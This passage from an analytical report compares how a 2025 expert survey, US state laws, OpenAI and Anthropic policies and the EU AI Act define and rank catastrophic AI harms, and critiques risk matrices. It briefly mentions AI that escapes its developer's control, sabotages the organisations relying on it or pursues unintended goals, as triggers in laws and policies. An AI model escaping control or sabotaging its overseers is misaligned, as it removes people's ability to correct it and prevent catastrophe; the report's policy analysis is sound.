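| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% | 3.09 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% | 3.13 |
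| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% | 3.21 |

These risks have almost the same average level, with only 0.05 points between the first and the fifth. They differ much more in the chance of catastrophe, where the figure for dangerous capabilities is 1.7 times the figure for false information.

The last column is not in the study but is calculated from its two published figures. If M is the average level and p the chance of catastrophe, the average over all the other outcomes is (M − 5p) / (1 − p). This average ranks false information first and dangerous capabilities last, exactly reversing the order by chance of catastrophe. The gaps are small, but they make sense. The panel expected false information to do a lot of serious damage in most futures but rarely to cause a disaster. It was less sure that dangerous capabilities would do much harm, but more worried about how bad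 that harm might be. A health ministry that plans for the most likely outcome and a government office that prepares for disasters could therefore reasonably start with different risks.

Charts of these results can hide the problem. MIT FutureTech plots the average level on one axis and the chance of at least substantial harm on the other, and treats risks in the upper right corner as the most urgent. Both numbers come from the same 100 points, so the second axis adds little independent information and is not the separate probability axis that Bostrom proposed.

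The order changed again when the researchers asked all 272 experts to choose, from the 24 risks, up to three that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent of the experts, more than twice the 12.5 per cent that each risk would have received if everyone had picked three at random. Next were power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation and influence at scale (22.1 per cent), and dangerous capabilities and loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 per cent each).

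Overreliance on AI came eighth on this list but twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that people may give extra weight to risks outside their field that come easily to mind, or that they may care about something the scale leaves out. The second explanation fits overreliance well, because the study defines it to include emotional dependence and weaker social ties but has no category for psychological harm among its ten areas of harm. One expert who chose overreliance wrote that it develops silently and is extremely hard to reverse once institutions have adopted it, and the severity scale doesn't measure those qualities either.

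Mitigations lowered the average for every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points. The chance of catastrophe stayed above 10 per cent for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm (12 per cent each), inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation (11 per cent each). It stayed at 5 per cent or more for all 24. The figure for competitive dynamics, the race between developers, fell by more than half, from 16.6 to 7 per cent. The experts may have thought this risk was easier to reduce than the others. But high figures also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues concede that they can't separate these explanations with their study design.

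### Why the experts' order differs from the incident counts

Two of the panel's top five risks, competitive dynamics and power centralisation, belong to the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harm, which accounts for only 2 per cent of the incidents in the MIT tracker. The two sources differ partly because the panel judged the size of harms up to 2030, while the tracker counts events that have already happened.

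How people assign causes matters just as much. People report to a database what went wrong after a company hurried, rather than the "competitive dynamics" behind it. One expert who rated competitive dynamics cited the death of a 16-year-old after long conversations with ChatGPT, and argued that competition pushes companies to make chatbots that keep users talking. A database would probably list the same death under the chatbot's behaviour, and other experts mentioned suicides when they rated loss of human agency. One harm can therefore raise the severity of several risks in the survey, while the tracker records it only once.

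The incident counts are better evidence of what newspapers currently report, but only the survey covers slow or future harms, so neither list can be used to correct the other. The survey's estimates are better supported for risks with past cases to learn from, such as cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed more about misalignment (AI that pursues goals its makers did not want), dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical rate to start from. Two of these were among the three risks that the experts thought most likely to cause a catastrophe.

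### What "a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe" covers

Losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a "catastrophe", a word readers are likely to associate with mass death. The scale effectively equates that sum with a million deaths, or $100,000 per death, and the financial threshold is far easier to reach. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the damage would count as catastrophic, even in a future that was good for society overall. Inequality and unemployment seem unlikely to kill a million people by 2030, so the 11 per cent for that risk presumably reflects financial or social damage more than deaths.

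The experts also interpreted the financial threshold differently. In their comments, some converted $100 billion over five years into $20 billion a year and said that cyberattacks and scams involving AI had already passed that mark. On this reading, a catastrophe is certain. An expert looking for a single event that costs $100 billion might give it a 2 per cent chance. The wording of the question allows both readings. A panel average of 20 per cent could mean that every expert gave a 20 per cent chance, or that a fifth of them were certain and the rest thought it impossible.

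Saeri and colleagues acknowledge several of these problems. They accept that "authoritarian lock-in" might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, that each expert may have concentrated on whichever area was easiest to imagine, and that the scale has no level for a loss of $50 billion. They reply that comparing 24 very different risks requires a common scale, that they used the best one they could find after testing it on six experts, and that another level would have made a long survey longer for little gain. They call the 10 per cent line a reference point, and warn that small changes to the anchors could move a risk across it. This is a fair defence of running the survey, but it does not make the percentages easier to interpret.

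Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, announced the results on an online forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo raised a further doubt by asking how much the probabilities would change if the question covered all sources of risk and not only AI. If they would change little, AI may have become associated with dangers that it has barely increased. An expert on the panel had run into the same difficulty with a formula that estimates kidney function. The formula overestimates kidney function for some groups of patients, so fewer of them receive transplants and more die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance would not pay for. The survey did not specify what to compare the formula with, so it was unclear whether to attribute all of these deaths to the formula or only those that the blood test would have prevented.

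Combining the 18 risks into one forecast would also be a mistake because they are not independent. A single engineered pandemic, for example, could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and governance failure at once. If the risks were independent and each had a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 per cent. If every catastrophe came from the same few events, the combined chance could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined chance and caution against inferring that it is high.

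*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, MIT's web summary of the study, is less cautious than the paper. It states that most established frameworks for governing risk would class a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. One of the two frameworks cited in the paper deals with dam safety. Engineers who apply it know what counts as a failure and can estimate how many people live downstream. The survey's 10 per cent could refer to lost wages, a surveillance state or a million deaths, and a government would hardly respond to those in the same way. There is still reason to worry, because even if only a tenth of the panel's figure for weapons and cyberattacks concerned mass death, the chance would be about 2 per cent in five years, which few people would accept from a dam.

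### Why forecasting tournaments gave lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues report that earlier forecasting tournaments, in which participants put probabilities on precisely defined future events, produced much lower estimates of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030. The highest of these is about a sixtieth of the panel's figure for dangerous capabilities.

Different definitions of catastrophe could explain much of that gap. Saeri and colleagues note that one tournament defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths, while their own definition began at one million. If a quarter of the panel's catastrophes involved a million deaths, and one in fifty of those reached 800 million, a 20 per cent chance on the panel's scale would become 0.1 per cent on the tournament's. Those two fractions are invented, and the survey has no data to replace them, so neither set of estimates can be used to confirm or contradict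 the other.

There is little support for Saeri and colleagues' claim that their survey results broadly match forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten. The Metaculus question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss, which is a much lower threshold for deaths than the survey used and a higher one for money. A factor of ten is also a generous margin, since an estimate of 2 per cent would count as agreeing with one of 20 per cent.

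The panel's estimates may be too high. Studies of long-range forecasting have found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate prediction. Of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 took part, and those who worry about AI may have been readier to accept. Others volunteered. Participants rated only the risks in their own field, and the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency, so the risks in the severity ranking were not all rated by the same people.

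Saeri and colleagues respond that general forecasters lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. This supports the ranking of the risks better than it supports the percentages, and even the ranking is less reliable if experts in one field are more anxious than those in another. A panel that included a few dozen superforecasters and rated deaths and financial losses on separate scales would settle more than surveying the same specialists again.

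The panel may also have rated some risks too low. It finished in November 2025, several months before AISI reported that a model had taken over one of its simulated networks from start to finish. That result might well have raised the ratings for cyberattacks, although it would have mattered less for power centralisation or the environment.

### How the public grades harm

The public's sense of severity matters as well as that of specialists, because the public bears most of the harm. The Delphi panel rated users and other affected people as highly to extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, but at most moderately responsible for addressing those risks. Asking these people how bad a harm is could also show whether a scale written by researchers matches ordinary judgement.

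In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) asked 1,696 internet users in eight countries to judge the severity of harmful material on social media. In every country, perceived severity grew exponentially as the content became worse, with each step up multiplying the severity instead of adding a fixed amount.

This matters for the Delphi study's risk ranking, which averages scores that rise by one point per severity level. Moving from severe to catastrophic therefore counts the same as moving from negligible to minor. Two hypothetical risks show what happens if each level instead counts twice as much as the one below.

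| Level | Equal steps | Doubling steps | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 0% | 10% |
| Minor | 2 | 2 | 10% | 15% |
| Substantial | 3 | 4 | 40% | 20% |
| Severe | 4 | 8 | 40% | 30% |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 16 | 10% | 25% |
| Average with equal steps | | | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| Average with doubling steps | | | 6.6 | 7.6 |

Risk A ranks first if the steps between severity levels are equal, and second if each step is twice as large as the last. Among the Delphi study's top five risks, competitive dynamics and power centralisation could similarly switch places, because competitive dynamics has a slightly higher average (3.49 against 3.47) but power centralisation has a higher chance of catastrophe. False information would probably fall further behind dangerous capabilities, which have both a higher average and a higher chance of catastrophe. Doubling is a modest assumption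 given the Delphi study's anchors for physical harm, where "substantial" stops at 99 casualties and "severe" extends to a million deaths.

The finding doesn't show which weights are right. The participants judged online content well before ChatGPT appeared, and a steep curve for hateful posts may not apply to pandemics or lost jobs. How bad something feels can also differ from how much damage it does.

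Jiang and colleagues found that people in different countries agreed on the shape of the curve, but the types of content they considered most severe varied significantly from country to country. They concluded that platforms should not apply one set of priorities everywhere. Developers of LLMs face the same difficulty when they train a filter on a single set of severity labels and then offer the chatbot worldwide. Experts' rankings of the 24 risks in the Delphi survey might also differ by region, but 79 per cent of the panel came from Europe or North America, and too few came from Africa and Asia to find out.

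### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics argue that public concern is limited and that the most extreme risks use it up. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The essay objects that people can care about both, and about the links between them.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates the steps in the critics' claim. In one version, talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT's success brought in the investment and the rush to build more such systems then made people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did cause the hype, more money for AI would not necessarily mean less effort against biased or unsafe systems.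 The paper takes one variant more seriously. Technology executives who resist regulation and promise to regulate themselves could well distract from present harms, but whether talk of extinction made them prominent is a separate question.

In 2025, Hoes and Gilardi tested the psychological part of the claim with experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people in these experiments who encountered stories about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about the harms AI is causing now. This is good evidence against the idea that one worry simply pushes out another, and better evidence than the speculation on either side.

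It leaves the dispute about institutions open. People can worry more about a pandemic without worrying less about biased hiring, but regulators have limited budgets and parliaments have limited time. According to the same review, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social, economic and environmental harms less visible. To test that, researchers would have to track grants, staff and new laws over several years and compare them with the attention that extinction received. The Delphi study's question about top concerns comes a little closer to measuring this trade-off than the experiments do, because each expert who picked weapons had one fewer pick for other risks. Even so, disinformation and the loss of a shared sense of reality, which experts described as already under way, finished third and joint fourth.

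## Where laws and company policies draw the line

A legislature or company has to settle on one definition of catastrophe, which experts answering a survey don't have to do, because the definition determines when special duties apply, such as publishing a safety plan, reporting an incident or withholding a model. Current definitions are good evidence of what institutions have agreed to treat as grave, but weaker evidence of how grave a harm is, since some of the figures in them were negotiated and changed between drafts.

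### More than 50 people or $1 billion

California's law SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), applies to "frontier models", the largest general-purpose models. Its central term is "catastrophic risk". This means a risk, both foreseeable and material, that such a model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property damage or losses of more than $1 billion. All of the harm must arise from a single incident, in which the model does at least one of these things:

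- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commits a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's amended text of the RAISE Act has the same two figures. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) followed in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls its definition "virtually identical" to the other two. The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits,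 according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the audits start in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state-level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty for a first violation at $1 million, a thousandth of the property damage figure in the definition.

California and New York both lowered the number of victims in their thresholds but kept the $1 billion figure. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an early version of SB 53 gave the threshold as more than 100 people, and a later committee analysis gave it as more than 50. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 applied to the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).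 An amendment then changed that number to match California's.

Three states use the same number because two of them copied the third, so their agreement does not reflect three separate judgements. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act themselves used the AI companies' own safety frameworks as a foundation.

Of this report's three cases, only the pathogen can meet the state definition, and only if the model gave expert-level help. The overdose doesn't meet it because there is only one victim. The biased screening doesn't either, because it injures nobody, destroys no property and isn't on the list of conduct.

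### What the companies count as severe

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 60 people could therefore count as catastrophic under California law but fall far short of severe under OpenAI's policy. OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the worst risks receive attention in proportion to their size, and that it deals with lesser harms by other means.

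Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a kind of risk only if, besides being large, it is plausible, measurable, new compared with what people could already do, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Because of the last condition, the framework may exclude a harm that builds up slowly and that society could still correct along the way, however large it becomes.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for regulators. According to OpenAI (2026), it explains how the company's practices match SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, while the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation. The new document covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm", a phrase that closely follows the Californian definition.

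Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, sets no general threshold in deaths or dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in what it calls its plain meaning, for harms such as existential threats or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. It expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition and handles SB 53 in separate compliance documents. The policy gives a concrete benchmark only for new kinds of chemical and biological weapon, where the harm in question is an event comparable to COVID-19 or worse. That pandemic killed millions of people, so the benchmark is far above the Californian threshold and probably well above OpenAI's.

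Leaving out the number has some merit, because nobody can forecast to within a factor of ten how many people a weapon that doesn't exist would kill. But without a number, an outsider can't easily show that Anthropic has misjudged a case.

OpenAI and Anthropic both base their duties on what a model can do, so the duties apply before anyone has come to harm. OpenAI has two capability levels: a "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. Anthropic has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for AI that speeds up research. The sabotage threshold concerns acts that lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". Such sabotage need not kill anyone itself, but it takes away people's chance to prevent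 a later catastrophe. This concern is close to the philosophers' argument for keeping options open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, likewise makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats from misaligned AI.

### Deciding whether a model has crossed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It based this on internal tests and expert assessments from the preceding days. On 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI acted in August because it could not rule out Critical capabilities, without waiting for proof that Astra could cause thousands of deaths, which no test could have supplied.

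Anthropic handled doubt differently in a decision about biology. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, the company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, which meets the lower of its two thresholds for such weapons. It judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of the upper threshold, which is the ability to replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic released the version for general use, Claude Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. Anthropic may have had stronger evidence than OpenAI that its model fell short, so the two decisions don't show that OpenAI is the more cautious company.

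Anthropic has had the most trouble with its threshold for automated research, which does not depend on a number of victims. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it sees or expects a doubling in the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automation. Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for ninefold growth overall. At the doubled rate, overall growth in a year would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

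Someone then has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without AI's help. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. On 22 September it reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling due to AI. On 10 November it declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes that day's filing to the US securities regulator, in which Anthropic based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns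 a single model and the other the direction of the company's research.

Outsiders had already suggested an earlier date. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the verdict on Mythos 5.2 and cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times. That estimate was for another Anthropic model of roughly similar ability, and faster research doesn't necessarily bring equally faster progress, as the policy warns. Even so, the estimate makes it hard to be confident whether the true figure was above or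 below two.

### The European Union's tiers

The EU AI Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, which include recruitment, credit scoring and much police work. Companies must also tell people when they are talking to a machine. Most other uses have no special requirements.

The screening software belongs in the high-risk tier because it filters job applications. It would belong there whether it denied 2,000 people an interview through bias or had no bias. The overdose is harder to classify. Software sold for calculating doses can count as high-risk because it is a medical device, but a general chatbot that a patient asks about a drug usually does not. A tier based on use therefore reflects the expected risk of a whole class of systems, and is a poor guide to how badly any one of them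 will hurt someone.

Article 7 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission add uses to the high-risk list, based on criteria that include how intense the harm could be, how many people it could affect, whether it would fall disproportionately on one group, whether those people could opt out, and how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome. These criteria are close to the three dimensions in the UN's guidance for companies. The Act is the only law discussed here in which reversibility helps determine how strictly the state regulates an ordinary use of AI.

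However, the criterion does less to distinguish between uses than it appears to. Article 7 adds that outcomes with an adverse impact on health, safety or fundamental rights do not count as easily reversible. The Commission may only add uses that threaten one of these, so nearly every candidate will meet the criterion. Under this test, the wrongful rejection of a job applicant is not easily reversible, whether the employer corrects it within a week or never does. The rule stops companies from arguing that a complaints form makes everything reversible, but it does not help the Commission rank one rights violation against another.

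The pathogen comes under a separate part of the Act, on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the chain of companies that build on the model. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no threshold for deaths, but it presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced models if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Illinois figure.

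The European definition covers harms that the American ones exclude, because wide reach can be enough to qualify and harm to rights counts as well as loss of life. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, list harmful bias and disinformation among the possible systemic risks. If hundreds of employers bought screening tools built on one advanced model, a small bias in that model could affect hiring at all of them. This would count as a systemic risk only if the bias were specific to the most advanced models, and an older, weaker model could easily have the same bias.

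### Dollars per death

Several of these texts give both a number of deaths and an amount of money. Dividing the money by the deaths allows a rough comparison between the texts. The table also includes the top level of the Delphi survey's scale.

| Text | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi survey, "catastrophic" | 1 million dead | $100 billion | $100,000 |
| SB 53, the RAISE Act as amended, SB 315 | 50 dead or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
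| OpenAI, "severe harm" | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | About $100 million |
| Anthropic, "catastrophic risk" | No general figure | No figure | None |
| EU AI Act, "systemic risk" | No figure | No figure | None |

OpenAI's ratio is based on reading "thousands" as 1,000 and "hundreds of billions" as $100 billion. Under other readings, the ratio ranges from about $10 million to $1 billion.

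It would be a mistake to read the last column as what each institution thinks a life is worth. The figures are alternative triggers, joined by "or", and either is enough by itself. With D for the number of people killed or seriously injured and L for the property loss, the state laws apply a rule of the form

D > 50 or L > $1 billion.

If $20 million were a price, the rule would add the two together:

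D × $20 million + L > $1 billion.

Suppose an AI system carries out a cyberattack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property. Under the second rule, the attack qualifies with a total of $1.7 billion, counting each death as $20 million. Under the actual rule it doesn't qualify, because it falls short of both 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage. New York's amendment also shows that the two thresholds don't set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. The legislature lowered the death threshold from 100 to 50 and kept the damage threshold at $1 billion. This doubled the ratio from $10 million to $20 million per death, though no one in the state government had proposed doubling the value of a life.

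The ratio shows which threshold an event will reach first. If the damage per death is above the ratio in the table, the event reaches the damage threshold before the death threshold. For example, a growing disaster that does $1 million of damage for every person it kills would reach the state laws' threshold of 50 victims at only $50 million of damage, before it reached their damage threshold. On the Delphi scale, the same disaster would reach the damage threshold of $100 billion first, at 100,000 deaths, which is a tenth of the death threshold. The survey's scale is therefore far more sensitive to economic loss, relative to deaths, than the laws or OpenAI's policy.

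The thresholds also vary far more in the column for people than in the column for money. Those for money run from $1 billion to about $100 billion, a factor of about 100, while those for people run from 50 to 1 million, a factor of 20,000. Some of this variation arises because the states were deciding where a developer's special duties should begin, while the researchers were describing the top of a five-level scale. Even so, a reader who knows only that a law, a company policy and a panel of experts all address catastrophe from AI can infer very little about how many deaths each means by it.

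### Two days for a power grid, ten for a death

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models carry systemic risk promise to report serious incidents to the authorities. This produces another kind of ranking, because the deadline for the first report depends on what happened.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
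|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadlines make more sense as a ranking of urgency than of severity. If they ranked severity, a disrupted water supply would count as worse than a death, and a stolen model as worse than both a death and a ruined ecosystem. A fault in a power grid can spread to other grids within hours, and other operators may be running the same model. Thieves can copy a stolen model while the company is still writing its report. A death is already irreversible when the reporting period begins, and it can take a while to find out whether a chatbot was involved, as the lawsuits over teenagers' suicides show.

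Urgency doesn't explain everything in the table. Deaths have a shorter reporting deadline than serious injuries, even though quick action can still help an injured person and can't help a dead one, so the order here seems to follow severity. The word "irreversible" in the first row is also odd, because an early warning would help most with a disruption that engineers could still reverse. A company has ten days to report deaths whether one person died or a thousand did, so ranking harms by their deadlines would ignore scope.

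American deadlines distinguish less between types of harm. Illinois normally gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), and California gives them 15 days. Both states shorten the deadline, in California to 24 hours, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The shorter deadline depends only on urgency, since it applies only while people can still be protected.

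### Harms below the thresholds

High thresholds may leave the most common harms without a regulator. Suppose 1,000 people died in a year, in separate incidents, after chatbots recommended fatal drug doses. The total would be twenty times the threshold in the state laws, but their definition of catastrophic risk would cover none of the deaths, because no single incident would reach the threshold and bad medical advice isn't on the laws' list of conduct.

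Persuasion is the clearest case of a company dropping a harm from its safety framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI would stop testing new models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. OpenAI's reason was that such risks did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, disagreed with this reasoning. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but he did not think this excuses the developer. He also noted that the first version of the framework had included a Critical level for content that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief.

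The persuasion experiments described earlier support both sides to some extent. An average shift that falls to 1.9 points within months is far below that Critical level, so OpenAI could reasonably doubt that the risk belonged beside biological weapons. But a criterion of sudden or irremediable damage will miss a slight effect on millions of people, and without tests before release, nobody will notice early if the effect grows. The same Fortune article (2025) reports that some members of the European Parliament had a similar worry about a draft of the EU Code, which made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code lists harmful manipulation among the four risks that signatories must always assess, so a company that signs it may have to assess a risk it has dropped from its own policy.

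Defenders of high thresholds reply that other rules cover less severe harms. A law on catastrophic risk doesn't legalise harms below its threshold. If a chatbot's advice poisons someone, the family can sue, and fraud is a crime whoever writes the message. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on societal effects, and OpenAI points to its wider set of safety measures. ZwillGen (2025) also describes state bills on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. A single law covering everything from insults to pandemics would either overwhelm regulators with minor cases or set duties too light for the most serious ones.

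The reply is convincing for harms whose victims know about them, but much less so for diffuse harms. The 2,000 applicants who miss an interview because of the biased screening don't know it, so they are unlikely to sue. Anti-discrimination law applies to the employer, but the bias is small enough to pass a common check. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a group's selection rate is suspect if it falls below four-fifths of the most successful group's. In the screening example the rates are 19 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 95 per cent. A statistician with the records of all million applicants would easily detect the gap, because it is about ten times the standard error. The state laws on frontier models don't require anyone to check for it. The EU's duties for high-risk systems, once they apply, will at least require the software's maker to examine its training data for bias.

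## Ranking harms that differ in reach

A legal threshold separates the harms above it from those below, but a developer or regulator with limited staff must also rank the harms within each group. The usual method ranks them by expected harm, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, so a one in ten chance of 50 deaths counts the same as five certain deaths. For many of the risks from language models, nobody has good estimates of both probability and size. Many organisations therefore use a simplified version of the method, the risk matrix.

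### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

A risk matrix is a table with bands of probability along one side and bands of severity, meaning the total size of the harm, along the other. Each cell has a priority, often the product of the two band numbers. Suppose a company uses three bands for the chance that a fault causes deaths within a year: 1 for under 10 per cent, 2 for 10 to 50 per cent and 3 for anything higher. Its bands for the number of deaths are 1 for under 10, 2 for 10 to 999 and 3 for 1,000 or more. The faults in the table are invented.

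| Fault | Chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems fail | 45% | 900 | 405 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Wrong drug doses | 55% | 12 | 6.6 | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Bad first-aid advice | 11% | 10 | 1.1 | 2 × 2 = 4 |

The wrong doses rank first, although the hospital failure has about 60 times as much expected harm. The hospital failure also has nearly 370 times as much expected harm as the first-aid advice, but the two get the same score.

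*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that both faults are built into the method. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It does worst when more severe harms tend to be less likely. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases because they can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Harms from language models roughly follow this pattern, ranging from likely, minor harms such as wrong film dates to unlikely, severe ones such as pandemics.

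A matrix with two bands on each scale shows how this can happen. Chance and size both run from 0 to 1, and each scale is divided at 0.5. A risk is "low" if it is in the lower band on both scales, and "medium" if it is in the upper band on one. If size always equals 0.75 minus chance, a risk with a chance of 0.1 has a size of 0.65, so it is medium, with a product of 0.065. A risk with a chance of 0.4 has a size of 0.35, so it is low, but its product is 0.14. In this case every medium risk has a smaller product than every low one, so a random ranking would be more accurate.

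*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox that uses an American military standard. A leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour is rated medium and a leak of ten pounds once a week is rated high, even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week. Krisper also points out that users can often choose how to measure an input. Car makers may rate exposure to a hazard by how often it occurs or by how long it lasts, and the choice can change the score. Likewise, a chatbot error that affects one conversation in ten million would count as rare if measured per conversation, but as practically certain if measured per day for a chatbot that has a hundred million conversations a day.

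Cox advises using matrices cautiously and carefully explaining the judgements built into them, while Krisper would replace matrices with ranges of real numbers. For the wrong doses, Krisper is right, because a company can count the questions and the errors. For a pandemic, any range would be enormous. The two invented guesses earlier in this report differed by a factor of 500 million. Putting the pandemic in a coloured cell of a matrix would hide that uncertainty without reducing it.

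### Ten million uneasy users and twenty deaths

Even with exact numbers, expected harm is a good guide only if harms to different people can be added together. Suppose a company can repair only one of two faults in its chatbot this year. One fault makes the chatbot end conversations with a worrying remark, which leaves ten million users mildly uneasy for five minutes a day. The other makes it give wrong doses for an unusual combination of drugs and will kill twenty people.

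The unease totals 10,000,000 × 5 × 365 minutes, or about 34,700 years. If each of the twenty would have lived another 40 years, their deaths cost 800 years of life. Let w be the share of a minute's value that unease takes away. The unease is the larger harm in total if

34,700 × w > 800,

which is true for any w above about 2.3 per cent. At 5 per cent, the unease is equivalent to losing about 1,700 years of life, more than twice the loss from the deaths.

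On the view philosophers call full aggregation, the company should then repair the unease first. *Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) defends this kind of conclusion with a chain of comparisons. Norcross argues that billions of mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, that enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to a mutilation that would be worse than one death if enough people suffered it. If every step is right, and if "worse than" is transitive (when A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

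Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that "worse than" is transitive. Someone who rejects the last step must hold that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of everyone in the universe. Norcross finds that harder to believe than his own conclusion.

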